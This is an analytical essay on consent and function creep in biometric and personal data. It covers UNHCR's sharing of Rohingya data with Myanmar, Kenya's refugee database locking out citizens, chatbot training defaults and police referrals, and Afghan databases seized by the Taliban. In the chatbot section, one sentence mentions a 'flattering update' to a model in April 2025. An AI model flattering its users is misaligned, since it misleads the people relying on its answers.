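Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. Twenty-three said they had thought registration was a head count and a way to get the card. Three of them learned only after giving their data that it might be connected to repatriation.

An officer typed another man's answers into a computer and gave him a printed receipt in English. Walking back to his tent, the man noticed a box at the top saying that Myanmar could have his data. Somebody had marked it "yes" without asking him. He was one of only three of the 24 who could read English. He was angry, but he had already given his data and he needed the services. At an earlier community meeting, a senior UNHCR official had said that the agency would share information with Myanmar in future "if you agree".

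Only one of the 24 recalled an officer asking the question. "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card," he said. UNHCR's rule was that people who refused would still get the card, so on the agency's account he was mistaken. But his mistake was reasonable, and it shows why a right to refuse does little for people who don't believe they have it. He also assumed that UNHCR would let the data go to Myanmar only when it was safe to return, but the Myanmar military seized power in February 2021.

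By then Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names. Its foreign minister said the lists contained all the data it held on each person, including biometrics. UNHCR said it did not help draw up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 their data came from the joint registration, in analogue form such as images of thumbprints. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return.

Twenty-one of the 24 were among those cleared, and all 21 hid in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut unless the family left for Myanmar. Another had heard that his name was also on a Myanmar list of suspected militants and feared that his clearance was a trap. An aid worker said that camp leaders tried and failed to force cleared families onto buses in November 2018. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps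 to return.

UNHCR's data may not have led to all of these cases. Twelve of the 21 people were added to the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh was using data from the joint registration. The other nine may have been on earlier lists that used the government's own records.

### UNHCR's reply

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), the agency said it had run a wide information campaign beforehand, counselled refugees individually in their own languages, and asked about Myanmar separately and expressly. By its account, staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature and made clear that refusing would not affect aid. It said families who refused received the same services as everyone else.

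The agency also had a serious reason for wanting Myanmar to receive the data. Most Rohingya have no papers proving where they lived, and Myanmar treats them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. Unless someone records where they came from, Myanmar can deny that they have a home to return to. Many refugees had told UNHCR that they wanted to go back once it was safe. On this view, leaving them off the lists would also have put them at risk, and they might have found out only years later, when Myanmar refused to readmit them. UNHCR added that it had monitored the effects in both countries and found no harm, and that Bangladesh had kept its promise not to force anyone to leave.

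Human Rights Watch cited UNHCR's own repatriation handbook, under which staff should never directly link registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees may conclude that they can't have one without the other. UNHCR answered that the rule covers signing up to return, not checking who would be eligible. That reading of the wording is defensible, but the rule is meant to prevent refugees from thinking the two are linked, and the man who was afraid to say no had misunderstood in this way.

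### How far the interviews can settle it

Twenty-four is a tiny sample of more than 800,000 people, but its size is not the main weakness. Suppose UNHCR's officers had asked half of all refugees about Myanmar, and Human Rights Watch had chosen its 24 at random. The probability that at most one of them had heard the question would be

(1 + 24) × (1/2)^24

or about 1 in 670,000. Bad luck therefore can't explain the result.

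The choice of interviewees might make the evidence less reliable. Nearly all of them had found their names on a list and fled their homes, which gave them good reason to be angry with UNHCR, and that anger may have affected how they remembered registration. Some were recalling an interview from two years earlier. They may also have gone through the same few registration desks, in which case one careless team could explain many of their stories.

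On the other hand, if refusing kept a person's name off the lists, as UNHCR's account implies, then everyone added in 2019 should have been asked and agreed. Most of those interviewed remembered no such question, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that staff "always asked". The interviews make it likely that officers failed to ask some people, but are not enough to tell whether this happened to 2% of refugees or 90%.

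Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on anyone's memory. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with the refugees before registering them, so even someone who heard the question clearly and said yes lacked the most important information. UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. The agency also did not do the full data protection impact assessment (a study of what could go wrong for the people in a database) that its policy required before such an agreement. It said it had done several smaller risk assessments instead.

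The other evidence is the length of the lists. UNHCR said that the vast majority of refugees consented, but not how many refused. At least 830,000 names had gone to Myanmar by early 2021, when UNHCR counted some 880,000 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The two counts don't cover exactly the same people, but very few refugees can have kept their names off the lists by refusing. A population that had protested against this use of its data is unlikely to have then agreed to it almost unanimously, with full knowledge and no fear of losing aid.

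### What became of the list

Bangladesh sent the names in six batches between 2018 and 2020, according to *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025), from the Bangladeshi state news agency BSS. Myanmar has since been working through what appears to be the same list. The 2023 figure below comes from La Prensa Latina's *Bangladesh urged to halt Rohingya repatriation plan*, and the latest figure comes from ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026).

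| Date | People Myanmar had confirmed | Rough share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 42,000 | 5% |
| Early 2023 | 58,000 | 7% |
| April 2025 | 180,000 | 22% |
| July 2026 | 308,797 | 37% |

In 2023 Bangladesh and Myanmar tried to return Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, beginning with a pilot group of about 1,000. Seventeen Myanmar officials came to the camps in March and interviewed 449 refugees. Human Rights Watch (2023) spoke to 15 of them, and none had known in advance that they would be meeting Myanmar officials about going back. Some had heard from Bangladeshi administrators that the meeting was about resettlement in another country. One man said an administrator threatened to send the police if his family did not attend. On the first day the refugees also had to give thumbprints, but this reportedly stopped after community leaders objected. Global Issues' *Bangladesh must suspend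 plans to return Rohingya refugees to Myanmar* (2023) includes a warning about the plan from Tom Andrews, a UN expert, and cites reports that officials had coerced some refugees into the interviews.

This was coercion, whereas the problem at UNHCR's desks in 2018 was mostly missing information and unintended pressure. UNHCR lent boats to bring the delegation across. It said it took no part in the talks about the pilot, supported efforts to verify refugees, and considered conditions in Rakhine still unfit for a lasting return.

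Nobody has yet managed to carry out a repatriation plan. By the end of July 2026, Myanmar said it had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on the list. It accepted 308,797 as former residents of Rakhine, could not verify 113,507, and accused 4,241 of terrorist activities. It promised to take back the former residents when security improves, but a rebel force, the Arakan Army, now controls much of the state.

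These numbers give some support to both sides. A government that denies the Rohingya belong in Myanmar has now stated that more than 300,000 of them lived there, which is the kind of record UNHCR had hoped to create. The record became more valuable in November 2026, when the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to allow the Rohingya a safe and voluntary return. But the check also left 4,241 people accused of terrorism by the state that the court had just found guilty of genocide. The 113,507 people who failed the check may find that this counts against them. Nobody could have predicted which group a particular refugee would end up in, but staff could have told refugees before registration that all three outcomes were possible.

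The list may soon matter more. The day after the ruling, Bangla Mirror's *Dhaka eyes Rohingya repatriation within 18 months* (2026) reported that Bangladesh's state minister for foreign affairs, Humaiun Kobir, hoped to arrange safe passage home within 12 to 18 months if Rakhine had safeguards in place. If he succeeds, officials will be acting on answers that refugees gave nine years earlier, before the coup and before the Arakan Army took over much of their homeland. The obvious way to find out whether they still agree is to ask them again. Otherwise, their right to withdraw is now of little use, because UNHCR can correct its own files but can't delete Myanmar's.

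### Whether consent is the wrong test

Many data protection specialists would say that UNHCR should not have relied on consent. Data protection law usually recognises other grounds for using personal data, such as protecting someone's life, carrying out a task in the public interest, or pursuing a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. An agency that relies on one of these has to justify what it is doing instead of pointing to a signed consent form.

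Hayes and Marelli (2023) argue in *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy* that consent is often invalid in an emergency, because people in practice have to hand over their data to get aid and may not be able to understand where biometric data goes or what it could reveal. Hayes gave legal advice to the organisation, which helps people caught up in armed conflict, and Marelli runs its data protection office. The organisation decided to stop collecting thumbprints in place of signatures on consent forms, which had meant taking biometric data from people to record their permission.

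In its August 2019 biometrics policy, the ICRC (2019) relies on the public interest to justify using biometrics where its mandate requires it to identify people, such as when it names the dead or traces the missing. For distributing aid, it claims only a legitimate interest. It weighed that interest against the risks and concluded that efficiency did not justify a central database, since agencies had long distributed aid without one. Recipients can instead carry their biometrics on a card, which a card reader checks against the holder, and they can destroy the card if they change their minds. The ICRC keeps no copy of the data, so it has none to give a government that demands it.

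The policy puts the main duties on the organisation. Staff must first show that they could not achieve their purpose without biometrics. They must assess the risks, including whether they or their partners could resist a government's demand for the data. They must tell people why they are collecting it and who will receive it. If someone objects, staff must provide the service anyway. The ICRC will give biometrics to a government only if all of these conditions hold:

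- The transfer serves a vital interest of the person concerned or of someone else.
- The government needs the data to fulfil a humanitarian obligation.
- The person knows about the transfer and does not object, with an exception for people who are missing or dead.
- An assessment finds no risks that outweigh the benefits.
- The government promises in writing to use the data only for that purpose.

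The transfer to Myanmar probably could not have met these conditions in 2018. Return was not yet safe, so the vital interest was remote. There was also no full assessment, and a written promise from the government that had just driven the refugees out would have offered little protection.

Still, UNHCR could not simply have copied the ICRC. It has a mandate to register refugees, which the ICRC lacks. A card supports only a one-to-one check, so an agency that wants to catch people registering twice still needs a database. Bangladesh had also collected biometrics itself before the joint exercise began, and no UNHCR policy could have stopped it from sending those to Myanmar.

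Giving up consent has its own drawbacks. The organisation judges for itself what the public interest requires and whether its own interests are legitimate. The ICRC lets people complain to its Independent Data Protection Control Commission, but an aid recipient in a war zone is unlikely to reach it. The ICRC also requires only that people do not object, which is a weaker test than requiring them to agree. Someone too frightened to say no will find it even easier to say nothing, so dependency undermines a right to object as well. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024) heard that many national societies tracing separated families were not allowed to rely on the public interest instead of consent.

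It is probably better to treat the two purposes differently. Refugees in Bangladesh needed the Smart Card, and the authorities needed some data to issue it. Asking for consent to that was close to a formality, and requiring UNHCR to collect as little data as possible would have protected people better. Sending data to Myanmar was not necessary for the card, so consent was worth asking for because refugees could have refused without losing anything. UNHCR could have asked at a separate meeting, after everyone had their cards, and Human Rights Watch recommended a separation of this kind. Interviewing hundreds of thousands of people a second time would have been slow and expensive, but there was time because no return was imminent.

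Even then, consent alone should not have been enough. An agency that believes a transfer is too dangerous should not make it just because the refugee has signed a form. Requiring both the agency's justification and the refugee's agreement gives each a chance to stop a bad transfer.

### The switch in a chatbot's settings

AI developers also collect agreement from people who may not know they are giving it. In 2025, OpenAI could train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned a setting off. That August, Anthropic announced that it would start training on ordinary users' conversations with Claude if they allowed it, and showed them a switch already set to "on". As with the box on the Rohingya man's receipt, somebody else had filled in the answer. Unlike him, a chatbot user can find the switch, change it and keep using the service.

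A high participation rate under such a default says very little about what people want. Suppose that a share *s* of users notice the setting and make a choice, and that a share *q* of those choose to take part. Everyone else keeps the default. Then the participation rate is

- 1 − *s*(1 − *q*) if the default is "on"
- *sq* if the default is "off"

Subtracting the participation rate when the switch is off by default from the rate when it is on by default leaves 1 − *s*, the share of users who never made a choice. If the rates were 12% and 92%, then 80% of users never chose. The company could truthfully report that 92% were taking part, although only 12% would have said yes.

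Developers could measure this easily, since they already run A/B tests. They would randomly assign new users to one of the two defaults and publish the two rates. The calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to notice the setting, and a company that wanted more data might promote it more to the group that started with it off. But even a rough result would be better evidence of consent than the number of people who never changed the default. It would be simpler still to present the choice with neither answer selected.

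Withdrawal is only partly possible here too. Turning the setting off protects later conversations but doesn't remove earlier ones from a model that has already learned from them. The setting also controls only the use of people's words, not which version of the model they receive, so a user who had opted out of training could still have received the flattering update of April 2025. A person whose partner describes their quarrels to the chatbot can't opt out at all, because that person has no account.

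### Who can leave, and who can't

The comparison with refugees is weak for most adults, who would lose little by giving up a chatbot. A company training on a recipe request is also likely to do only a tiny fraction of the harm that a hostile state could do by learning where someone is. Many users might happily trade their conversations for a free service if the company asked them plainly. Their consent is mostly missing information, which would be easy to provide.

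Someone who regards a chatbot as their closest friend can leave, but leaving may be very painful. That pressure is real even though no company set out to threaten them, and it makes them less free to refuse.

Children depend on others to decide for them. OpenAI's terms in 2025 required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a parent who lets a child use a chatbot for homework has not necessarily agreed to months of private conversation about the child's troubles. One adult may also have decided for a whole family in refugee camps, where UNHCR described confirming each family's consent to the use of its data.

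The closest parallel is people whose institution chose the system. An employer may require staff to work with an AI assistant, a clinic may use one to write up consultations, and a benefits office may use one to sort claims. The institution signs the contract, and the worker, patient or claimant lives with the results. Their data may be safer than that of someone chatting at home, because OpenAI did not train on its business customers' data by default in 2025. But they can't easily avoid the system's mistakes, since a claimant, for example, can't take a rejected claim to a competing benefits office.

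The question about the surgeon and the rice helps to sort these cases. A benefits office can't decide a claim without using the claimant's data, so asking for consent to that adds little. Letting a supplier use the file to improve its next model isn't necessary for deciding the claim, so the office should ask about that separately and accept a refusal. Whether the office needs the AI system at all is debatable. An office with a long backlog might say that claimants would wait months without it, and a claimant with no savings might agree.

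Under the ICRC's rule, anyone who objects to the system still gets the service without it, and the same rule could work here. It costs money, because the office has to keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand. It also works only if those decisions take about as long as the automated ones. If an automated decision takes a day and a caseworker's takes three months, a claimant who needs the money for rent will choose the automated one, and the office will record that choice as consent.

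## How data and systems spread to new purposes

Function creep is the spread of data or a system to purposes other than those people gave their data for. People agree to the uses they have heard about, but the organisation holding the data may find another use years later, when asking everyone again would be slow and expensive.

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a data system's proper activity, and therefore one that people can reasonably contest. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so nobody debates it, but the system ends up serving a different purpose.

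Suppose a refugee gives her fingerprints to get a ration card, and the police later search them. If the agency told her when it took them that the police would have access, this is a disclosed second use, and the main concern is whether she could refuse. On UNHCR's account, Myanmar's receipt of Rohingya data was a use of this kind. If a hacker copied the prints and gave them to the police, this is a leak, which better security might have prevented. If the agency had planned all along to supply the police and didn't tell her, it deceived her. It is function creep if the agency collected the prints only for rations, then let the police check one suspect, then a list of suspects, and finally everybody, without consulting her again.

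Adding more people to a system is not function creep by itself. When UNHCR lowered the minimum age for its Afghan iris scans from 12 to 6, it exposed more children to the same check for the same purpose.

Real cases are harder to sort because agencies often leave future uses open. When UNHCR was buying its current biometric system, a vendor asked whether it planned to share the data with governments and had considered the legal implications. UNHCR replied that "biometrics will be used at UNHCR's discretion", according to *Project Profile*, Lepapa's (2026) investigation for the Kenyan publication The Elephant. Kornweitz, in *Function creep*, objects to the word "creep" because it makes a change of function sound like a technical accident, when people build algorithmic systems to serve many functions.

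### Why organisations reuse old data

Taking fingerprints from hundreds of thousands of people requires staff, equipment and months of queues. Searching the same fingerprints again for another reason takes little extra work. The longer an organisation keeps them, the more likely it is that someone will want to use them for a new purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year of a new and harmful use. Over *T* years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*T*. If an agency registers a child at three and keeps the record until the child applies for an identity card at 18, that chance is about 54%. Deleting the record after two years would reduce it to about 10%.

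Aid agencies rarely promise to delete data. One staff member interviewed for *Biometric data flows and unintended consequences of counterterrorism* (Jacobsen, 2022) said "we decided to remove the part about data deletion in our consent form", because the agency could not guarantee deletion. UNHCR told Lepapa that it keeps data only as long as its purposes require, but Human Rights Watch (2025) found that people UNHCR had registered in Kenya had no procedure for asking it to remove their records.

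Connecting databases multiplies their possible uses. According to The Elephant, Kenya's national population database combines records of births, deaths, identity cards, passports, immigration and refugees. Six sets of records make 15 possible pairs, and a seventh would add six more. Officials usually have a good reason for connecting records, such as detecting forged documents, but the connection also allows comparisons that nobody had in mind when collecting the data.

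Governments also ask for access to aid agencies' data, and the agencies need government permission to work. In April 2014, during a security operation that targeted Somalis in Nairobi, Kenyan law enforcement reportedly asked for UNHCR's refugee data. UNHCR refused because sharing it would have broken its data principles. Two years later, while handing over responsibility for registering refugees, UNHCR gave the Kenyan department for refugee affairs access to proGres, its registration database. An unnamed government source told Lepapa that the agency gave access only after officials had pushed it "to the wall". UNHCR says the agreement ruled out any use unrelated to protecting refugees.

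People also cite a system's apparent success in one place as a reason to use it in another. Lepapa traces UNHCR's registration project back to a scheme that Microsoft and other companies equipped after the Kosovo crisis. The iris trial on the Afghan border preceded a standard biometric system, which UNHCR developed with American backing and now uses in Kenya and more than 50 other host countries, according to The Conversation's *Countries around the world are using border surveillance systems*. Armies have done the same. US marines tested biometric checks on the people of Falluja, in Iraq, in 2004, and General David Petraeus later said that this experience was why he "pushed this hard" in Afghanistan. Jacobsen reports that the handheld scanners failed in the heat of the Afghan summer, a problem that their success in Iraq had not revealed.

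### Kenyan citizens in the refugee database

Dadaab, a group of refugee camps in Kenya near the Somali border, opened in 1991 for people fleeing Somalia's civil war. Many of the Kenyans living nearby were ethnic Somali herders who were no better off than the refugees. When droughts killed their animals, thousands of them went to the camps for food, medical care and schooling.

Farrah Budhul Uleh took his family there in May 2009. The Elephant reports that he hid his Kenyan identity card and told UNHCR he had fled fighting in Somalia, a country he had never visited. Staff took his fingerprints. In October 2023 he told Kenyan officials that he had lost his card, a trick people use to find out whether they are in the refugee database. They said they had revoked the card because they had found his fingerprints in the database. He received a new card in August 2025.

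Others, such as Amina Saida, had no part in the lie. She was two when her parents moved to Dadaab in 2006. When she applied for an identity card in 2022, an official told her that her fingerprints were in the refugee database and that she was from Somalia. She showed her parents' Kenyan identity cards but was still waiting for her own in April 2026 (Okata, 2026, *Stateless at Home*). Forced Migration Review describes children who were Kenyan citizens by birth but entered the database because their Kenyan mothers had married refugees and lived in the camps.

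Kenyans need an identity card to open a bank account, register a phone, take a formal job or pass a police checkpoint. Human Rights Watch interviewed 16 people whom officials had refused a card. One man had finished his university course six years earlier but had not graduated because he could not rent a gown without a card. Police detained two others overnight as they travelled to Nairobi to tell members of parliament about life without one.

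### How the same check came to work against citizens

Kenya first compared the two sets of fingerprints to keep its own citizens out of the camps. An official explained in 2006 that a match with the national register would show that a supposed refugee was a registered Kenyan. The check could not identify Kenyan children, because Kenyans register for identity cards only at 18. It also missed some adults, including Uleh, who had held a card since 1988. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2009 that the check was in use. It has since told The Elephant that nobody cross-matched fingerprints when registering refugees, and it has not explained the discrepancy.

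The authorities later ran the comparison in the other direction. According to Human Rights Watch, they check everyone who applies for an identity card against the list of refugees and reject anyone they find there. They once used matches to identify Kenyans who had registered as refugees, but now they use them to treat Kenyans as refugees. This fits Koops's definition because the databases and technique are the same but their purpose has changed. The first check could not identify the people now most at risk, because they were children when they went to the camps.

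A match shows that one person appears in both systems, but not which record is wrong. Officials had reason to fear that refugees would try to obtain Kenyan cards, so it matters how many did. Human Rights Watch gives an estimate of 40,000 Kenyans who registered as refugees, alongside roughly 278,000 Somalis. Kenyan law requires citizens to apply for a card, so suppose that all 40,000 do, and that a share *r* of the Somali refugees also try. The share of matches that belong to citizens is then

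40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 278,000*r*)

If 5% of the refugees apply, about 74% of the matches are citizens. Refugees would make up most of the matches only if more than about one in seven of them applied. A match is therefore a good reason to ask an applicant for more evidence, but not to reject the application.

It is less clear whose copy of the fingerprints officials used. The Elephant dates the problem from April 2016, when UNHCR opened proGres to the government. But Kenya began vetting double-registered people in 2015, and its lawyers cited a 2014 judgment on a similar claim, so some refusals probably came earlier. Those refusals may have relied on fingerprints held by Kenya's National Registration Bureau. UNHCR says it used to send each refugee on to the bureau, which took its own fingerprints before issuing a refugee card. But 15 of the 16 people Human Rights Watch interviewed remembered only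 UNHCR staff registering them. Neither UNHCR nor the government has confirmed that officials search proGres when someone applies for an identity card.

Either way, refusing people citizenship papers went beyond what they had given their fingerprints for. It is less clear whether the transfer to the government was also a new purpose. UNHCR had planned since 2005 to hand over proGres data, so it already intended to share the data of anyone who registered after that, including Uleh. UNHCR says it informs refugees about who may receive their data, but Uleh says staff asked only where his family came from.

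### What the court ordered, and what followed

Haki na Sheria, a rights organisation in the Kenyan town of Garissa, sued the government and UNHCR in August 2021 together with three of the people affected. The government answered that these people had caused their own troubles by lying, which was a crime, and that it needed time to make sure only real citizens got cards.

The High Court in Garissa largely sided with the petitioners on 21 January 2025. Kenya Law's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) records the judge's view that they had lied out of desperation, because the state had not given them food or health care, and that lying could not take away the citizenship they held by birth. He gave the authorities 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone officials had already vetted and cleared, and six months to start vetting the rest. He declined to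 declare people citizens before they had been vetted.

The petitioners lost their claim against UNHCR because the judge found that they had not proved a specific breach in its handover of their data. UNHCR has legal immunity and took no part in the case. The judge also disregarded a report from a legal officer at Privacy International, a campaign group, because nobody had sought permission to submit it. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether an aid agency may share such data.

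Haki na Sheria said in January 2026 that the government had missed the 60-day deadline and had only begun some small vetting exercises in October 2025. President William Ruto had meanwhile abolished the special vetting for Kenyan Somalis applying for identity cards, according to Kujenga Amani's *President Ruto's Decision to Scrap National ID Vetting for Kenyan Somalis* (2025), but people in the refugee database still had to go through separate vetting.

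| What the figure counts | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyans in the refugee database | about 40,000 | Estimate in Human Rights Watch |
| People cleared by vetting committees by 2021 | 14,762 in Garissa and 4,952 or 4,592 in Wajir (the judgment gives both) | The petitioners |
| Kenyans whom UNHCR helped to remove from proGres | at least 12,000 | UNHCR, to The Elephant |
| Kenyans cleared from the database since 2019 | at least 14,000 | Kenya's refugee commissioner, April 2026 |
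| Kenyans still in the database | 26,000 | The same commissioner |

The petitioners counted more than 19,000 cleared people in 2021, but five years later the commissioner could confirm only 14,000. Some people seem to have passed the vetting but stayed in the database. Leaving the database does not guarantee a card either. Adan Gure, whom officials vetted in 2020, told Okata that they had promised him a card within three months and he still did not have it. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) mentions that Kenya closed about 38,000 refugee records in December 2025, but does not break them down by nationality.

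### Refugee records and counter-terrorism

Aid data can also enter security systems by agreement. Jacobsen gives the example of UNHCR sharing biometric data with the US Department of Homeland Security. Lepapa reports that a 2019 memorandum covers refugees whom UNHCR refers for resettlement in the United States, and that other agencies with counter-terrorism duties, including the Departments of Defense and Justice, can access the records. Campaigners worry about refugees who never reach the United States but whose fingerprints stay in its systems.

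If people who hope to settle in the United States know they will be checked against security records, the check is a disclosed second use of their data, and few would call it unreasonable. Keeping the fingerprints of people who were turned down and searching them in unrelated investigations would be function creep. Jacobsen says that secrecy surrounds these agreements and that direct links between aid data and counter-terrorism are difficult to prove. The sharing is well established, but she does not document any case in which it led security forces to detain or attack a refugee.

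Her article gives a second example, from Puntland in Somalia, where the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran a biometric database of fishermen. In 2013 a report by the UN Secretary-General listed the database among measures against piracy. Whether that is function creep depends on what the FAO told the fishermen when it registered them.

The best argument for such connections is that they sometimes catch dangerous people. In May 2010, US border officers stopped someone entering from Mexico because they could search a military watchlist, which matched the person's fingerprints to some lifted from a bomb. But the watchlist was for finding suspects, whereas refugees at a registration desk are asking for help and can hardly refuse to give their data.

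### When a new use helps the people concerned

Some reuse benefits refugees. When UNHCR and the government share one database, refugees don't have to register separately with each, as they had been doing in Kenya. Linking refugee records to the national population system was also meant to let refugees obtain tax numbers. UNHCR (2026) points out that Kenya's Refugees Act of 2021 entitles refugees to identity papers that give access to services, and the state cannot issue these without knowing who people are.

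*Kenya's refugee policies win international praise, but fall short at home* (Crane, 2026) describes how Kenya has built on this with the Shirika Plan, an 11-year programme to turn its two big refugee complexes into ordinary municipalities. By the end of 2025, more than 7,000 refugees and asylum-seekers had joined the national health insurance scheme. That is less than 1% of the 835,836 in the country, and UNHCR reports that none of them could move around without restrictions. The benefits are real but have reached few people so far, while data sharing is already well advanced.

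Strictly limiting what data can be used for can also block uses that would protect people. A UNHCR project reported in 2008 that it had helped to identify more than 10,000 Kenyans registered as refugees at Dadaab, and expected to finish removing them from the register within months. If it had succeeded, many of the children among them would no longer have been registered as refugees when they turned 18. A rule against comparing refugee records with citizen records would have prevented this correction as well as the later refusals.

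Regulating what officials do with a match is therefore more useful than banning all comparisons. Kenya could have told applicants about the match, accepted their parents' cards as evidence and set a deadline for a decision. These steps would still have caught refugees with false papers. Judge Onyiego's order came close to this, but some people had already waited many years.

### New uses for chatbot conversations

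AI companies keep conversations to run their service, fix faults and catch abuse. A conversation reveals far more than a fingerprint, so it has more potential uses. Some of these uses stay close to the original purpose, such as replaying old conversations to test an unreleased model, but four others are more contentious.

Training on user conversations is a second use of that data, and companies mostly disclose it. For example, Anthropic announced its 2025 training policy, which covered new conversations and any old ones that users resumed. A resumed conversation is a borderline case, because the user wrote the earlier part when Anthropic did not train on such conversations by default.

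Courts have also demanded users' conversations. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. This was not function creep, because a court made the decision openly, OpenAI could contest it, and ChatGPT's own purpose did not change. But people who were not parties to the case still had their deleted conversations kept.

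Police referrals come closest to the definition. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations about plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not then referring cases of self-harm. The steps from scanning for abuse to human review to calling the police each look modest, but together they mean that what many people confide to a chatbot could be reported to the police. There is still a strong case for referrals. One man in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied talked of killing people at an AI company, and those people would surely have wanted a warning. The danger is that referrals will be extended to less serious offences, or to governments that treat dissent as a threat.

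Advertising can change the system as well as how its data is used. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect that December in most countries, and users could avoid it only by not talking to the assistant. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and said that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Both companies disclosed these second uses. A slower change could follow, because a company that sells advertising earns more when people keep talking. If that incentive begins to influence how a chatbot answers, the chatbot will have taken on a new function without anyone announcing it.

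The definition has a weakness here, because a company can avoid the charge of function creep by listing every conceivable use in a policy that hardly anyone reads. It also helps to ask whether people could have withheld or removed their data before the new use began. Most of Meta's users could stop talking to its assistant when they heard about the change. Amina Saida was a small child when she entered the refugee database, and she learned how being in it could affect her only when she applied for her card.

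## When the data reaches a hostile government

Kenya used refugee records to deny people identity cards. A government could use the same kind of records to find and kill people it regards as enemies. Such a government can get these records if their holder shares them lawfully, gives them up under pressure, loses them through theft or carelessness, or falls from power and leaves them to a successor.

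Lawful data sharing can put people in danger, as with the transfer of Rohingya data to Myanmar. In Iraq, the US military scanned the irises of the Sons of Iraq, Sunni fighters who had switched to its side. It later gave the scans to the country's Shia-led government, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Not the first time our allies' biometric info* (2021).

Passwords and encryption protect mainly against theft. They don't stop the data's holder from handing it over, and a new regime can order the staff to log in. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* reports that in November 2021 the Taliban told an Afghan court administrator to give them his password to the criminal case files.

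### Why the danger outlasts the project

The Afghan government launched an electronic identity card, the e-Tazkira, in 2010 with money from the United States, the European Union and the World Bank. Its system stores fingerprints, iris scans, a photograph, and the holder's religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession. The government the donors backed fell in August 2021, but the Taliban kept the system running. *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that the Taliban say they have issued more than 18.3 million cards. Returning refugees also want the card, but many struggle to get one because of cost and missing papers, according to *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026).

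Some Afghans had expected the records to change hands. A former deputy commander in the armed forces told Human Rights Watch that he had registered as a farmer, and five judges had also hidden their profession. But a false occupation is weak protection when the record includes an iris scan, because software can connect the farmer to the officer if the same iris appears in the army's files. People in danger can change their phone, address and even name, but their eyes and fingerprints will still match scans taken years earlier.

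### Who collected what in Afghanistan

The US military set up its central biometric database, ABIS, in 2004. In its guide for commanders in Afghanistan, it said they should enrol everyone living in their area, with a face photograph, iris scans and all ten fingerprints. The military had good reason to want some of this data, which helped to keep bomb-makers out of the Afghan security forces and off coalition bases, as former US intelligence officer Welton Chang explained in The World's *US biometric devices are in the hands of the Taliban*. But it also enrolled Afghans who worked for it, in the same database as suspected enemies.

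Aid bodies collected data that was less sensitive. UNHCR kept its iris codes of returning refugees, which had no names attached. The UN's development agency built a police payroll system in 2007 that did not use biometrics, and the UN's migration agency helped the interior ministry digitise paper identity cards.

| Database | Whose records it holds | What is known about Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
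| e-Tazkira, the national identity system | Ordinary citizens | The Taliban run it |
| ABIS, the US military's database | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including suspects, detainees and staff of US-funded projects | They captured devices holding some records; the main servers were elsewhere |
| AABIS, the Afghan forces' biometric database | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Human Rights Watch could not establish it |
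| APPS, the Afghan forces' pay database | About half a million records of soldiers and police | Sources conflict |
| The former intelligence agency's payroll | Its staff | A former official said the Taliban seized equipment; access to the payroll is unconfirmed |
| The Supreme Court's payroll | Judges and their families | Judges were convinced of it, but it is unconfirmed |
| UNHCR's iris database | Returning refugees, in over four million images without names | None reported |

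### The scanners lost in August 2021

During their final offensive, the Taliban seized some of the US military's HIIDE devices, handheld scanners that American soldiers had used to record people's irises, fingerprints and faces and to check them against existing records. The Intercept (2021) first reported the seizure, citing a US special operations official and three former members of the military.

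Two American military sources told Human Rights Watch that each scanner could store at least several thousand profiles. Five thousand profiles would be only 0.2% of the Afghan records in ABIS. But the stored profiles included people working for US projects in the surrounding area and showed which American agency they worked for, so even one scanner could endanger many people in a single district.

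The Taliban would have needed access to the American network to search the rest of ABIS. Experts interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* therefore thought the scanners gave only limited access to biometric data. The magazine's own reporting pointed to the Afghan government's databases as the greater threat.

Reading the data on a captured device may not be hard. German researchers bought another American military scanner, a SEEK II, on eBay for $68. SC Media's *US military device containing biometric data sold online* reports that it held the unencrypted details of 2,632 people behind a default password. The device was last used near Kandahar in 2012, and some of the people in it appeared to have worked with the US government. Nobody has published a count of the scanners the Taliban took. Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric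 data privacy could cost people's lives* reports that internal US documents suggest nobody had taught the operators how to limit the damage if they lost a scanner.

### What Human Rights Watch found in 2022

For its March 2022 report, Human Rights Watch interviewed 12 Afghans with expert knowledge of the biometric systems, six of them judges. It also spoke to five foreign researchers, three UN staff members and two US military officers.

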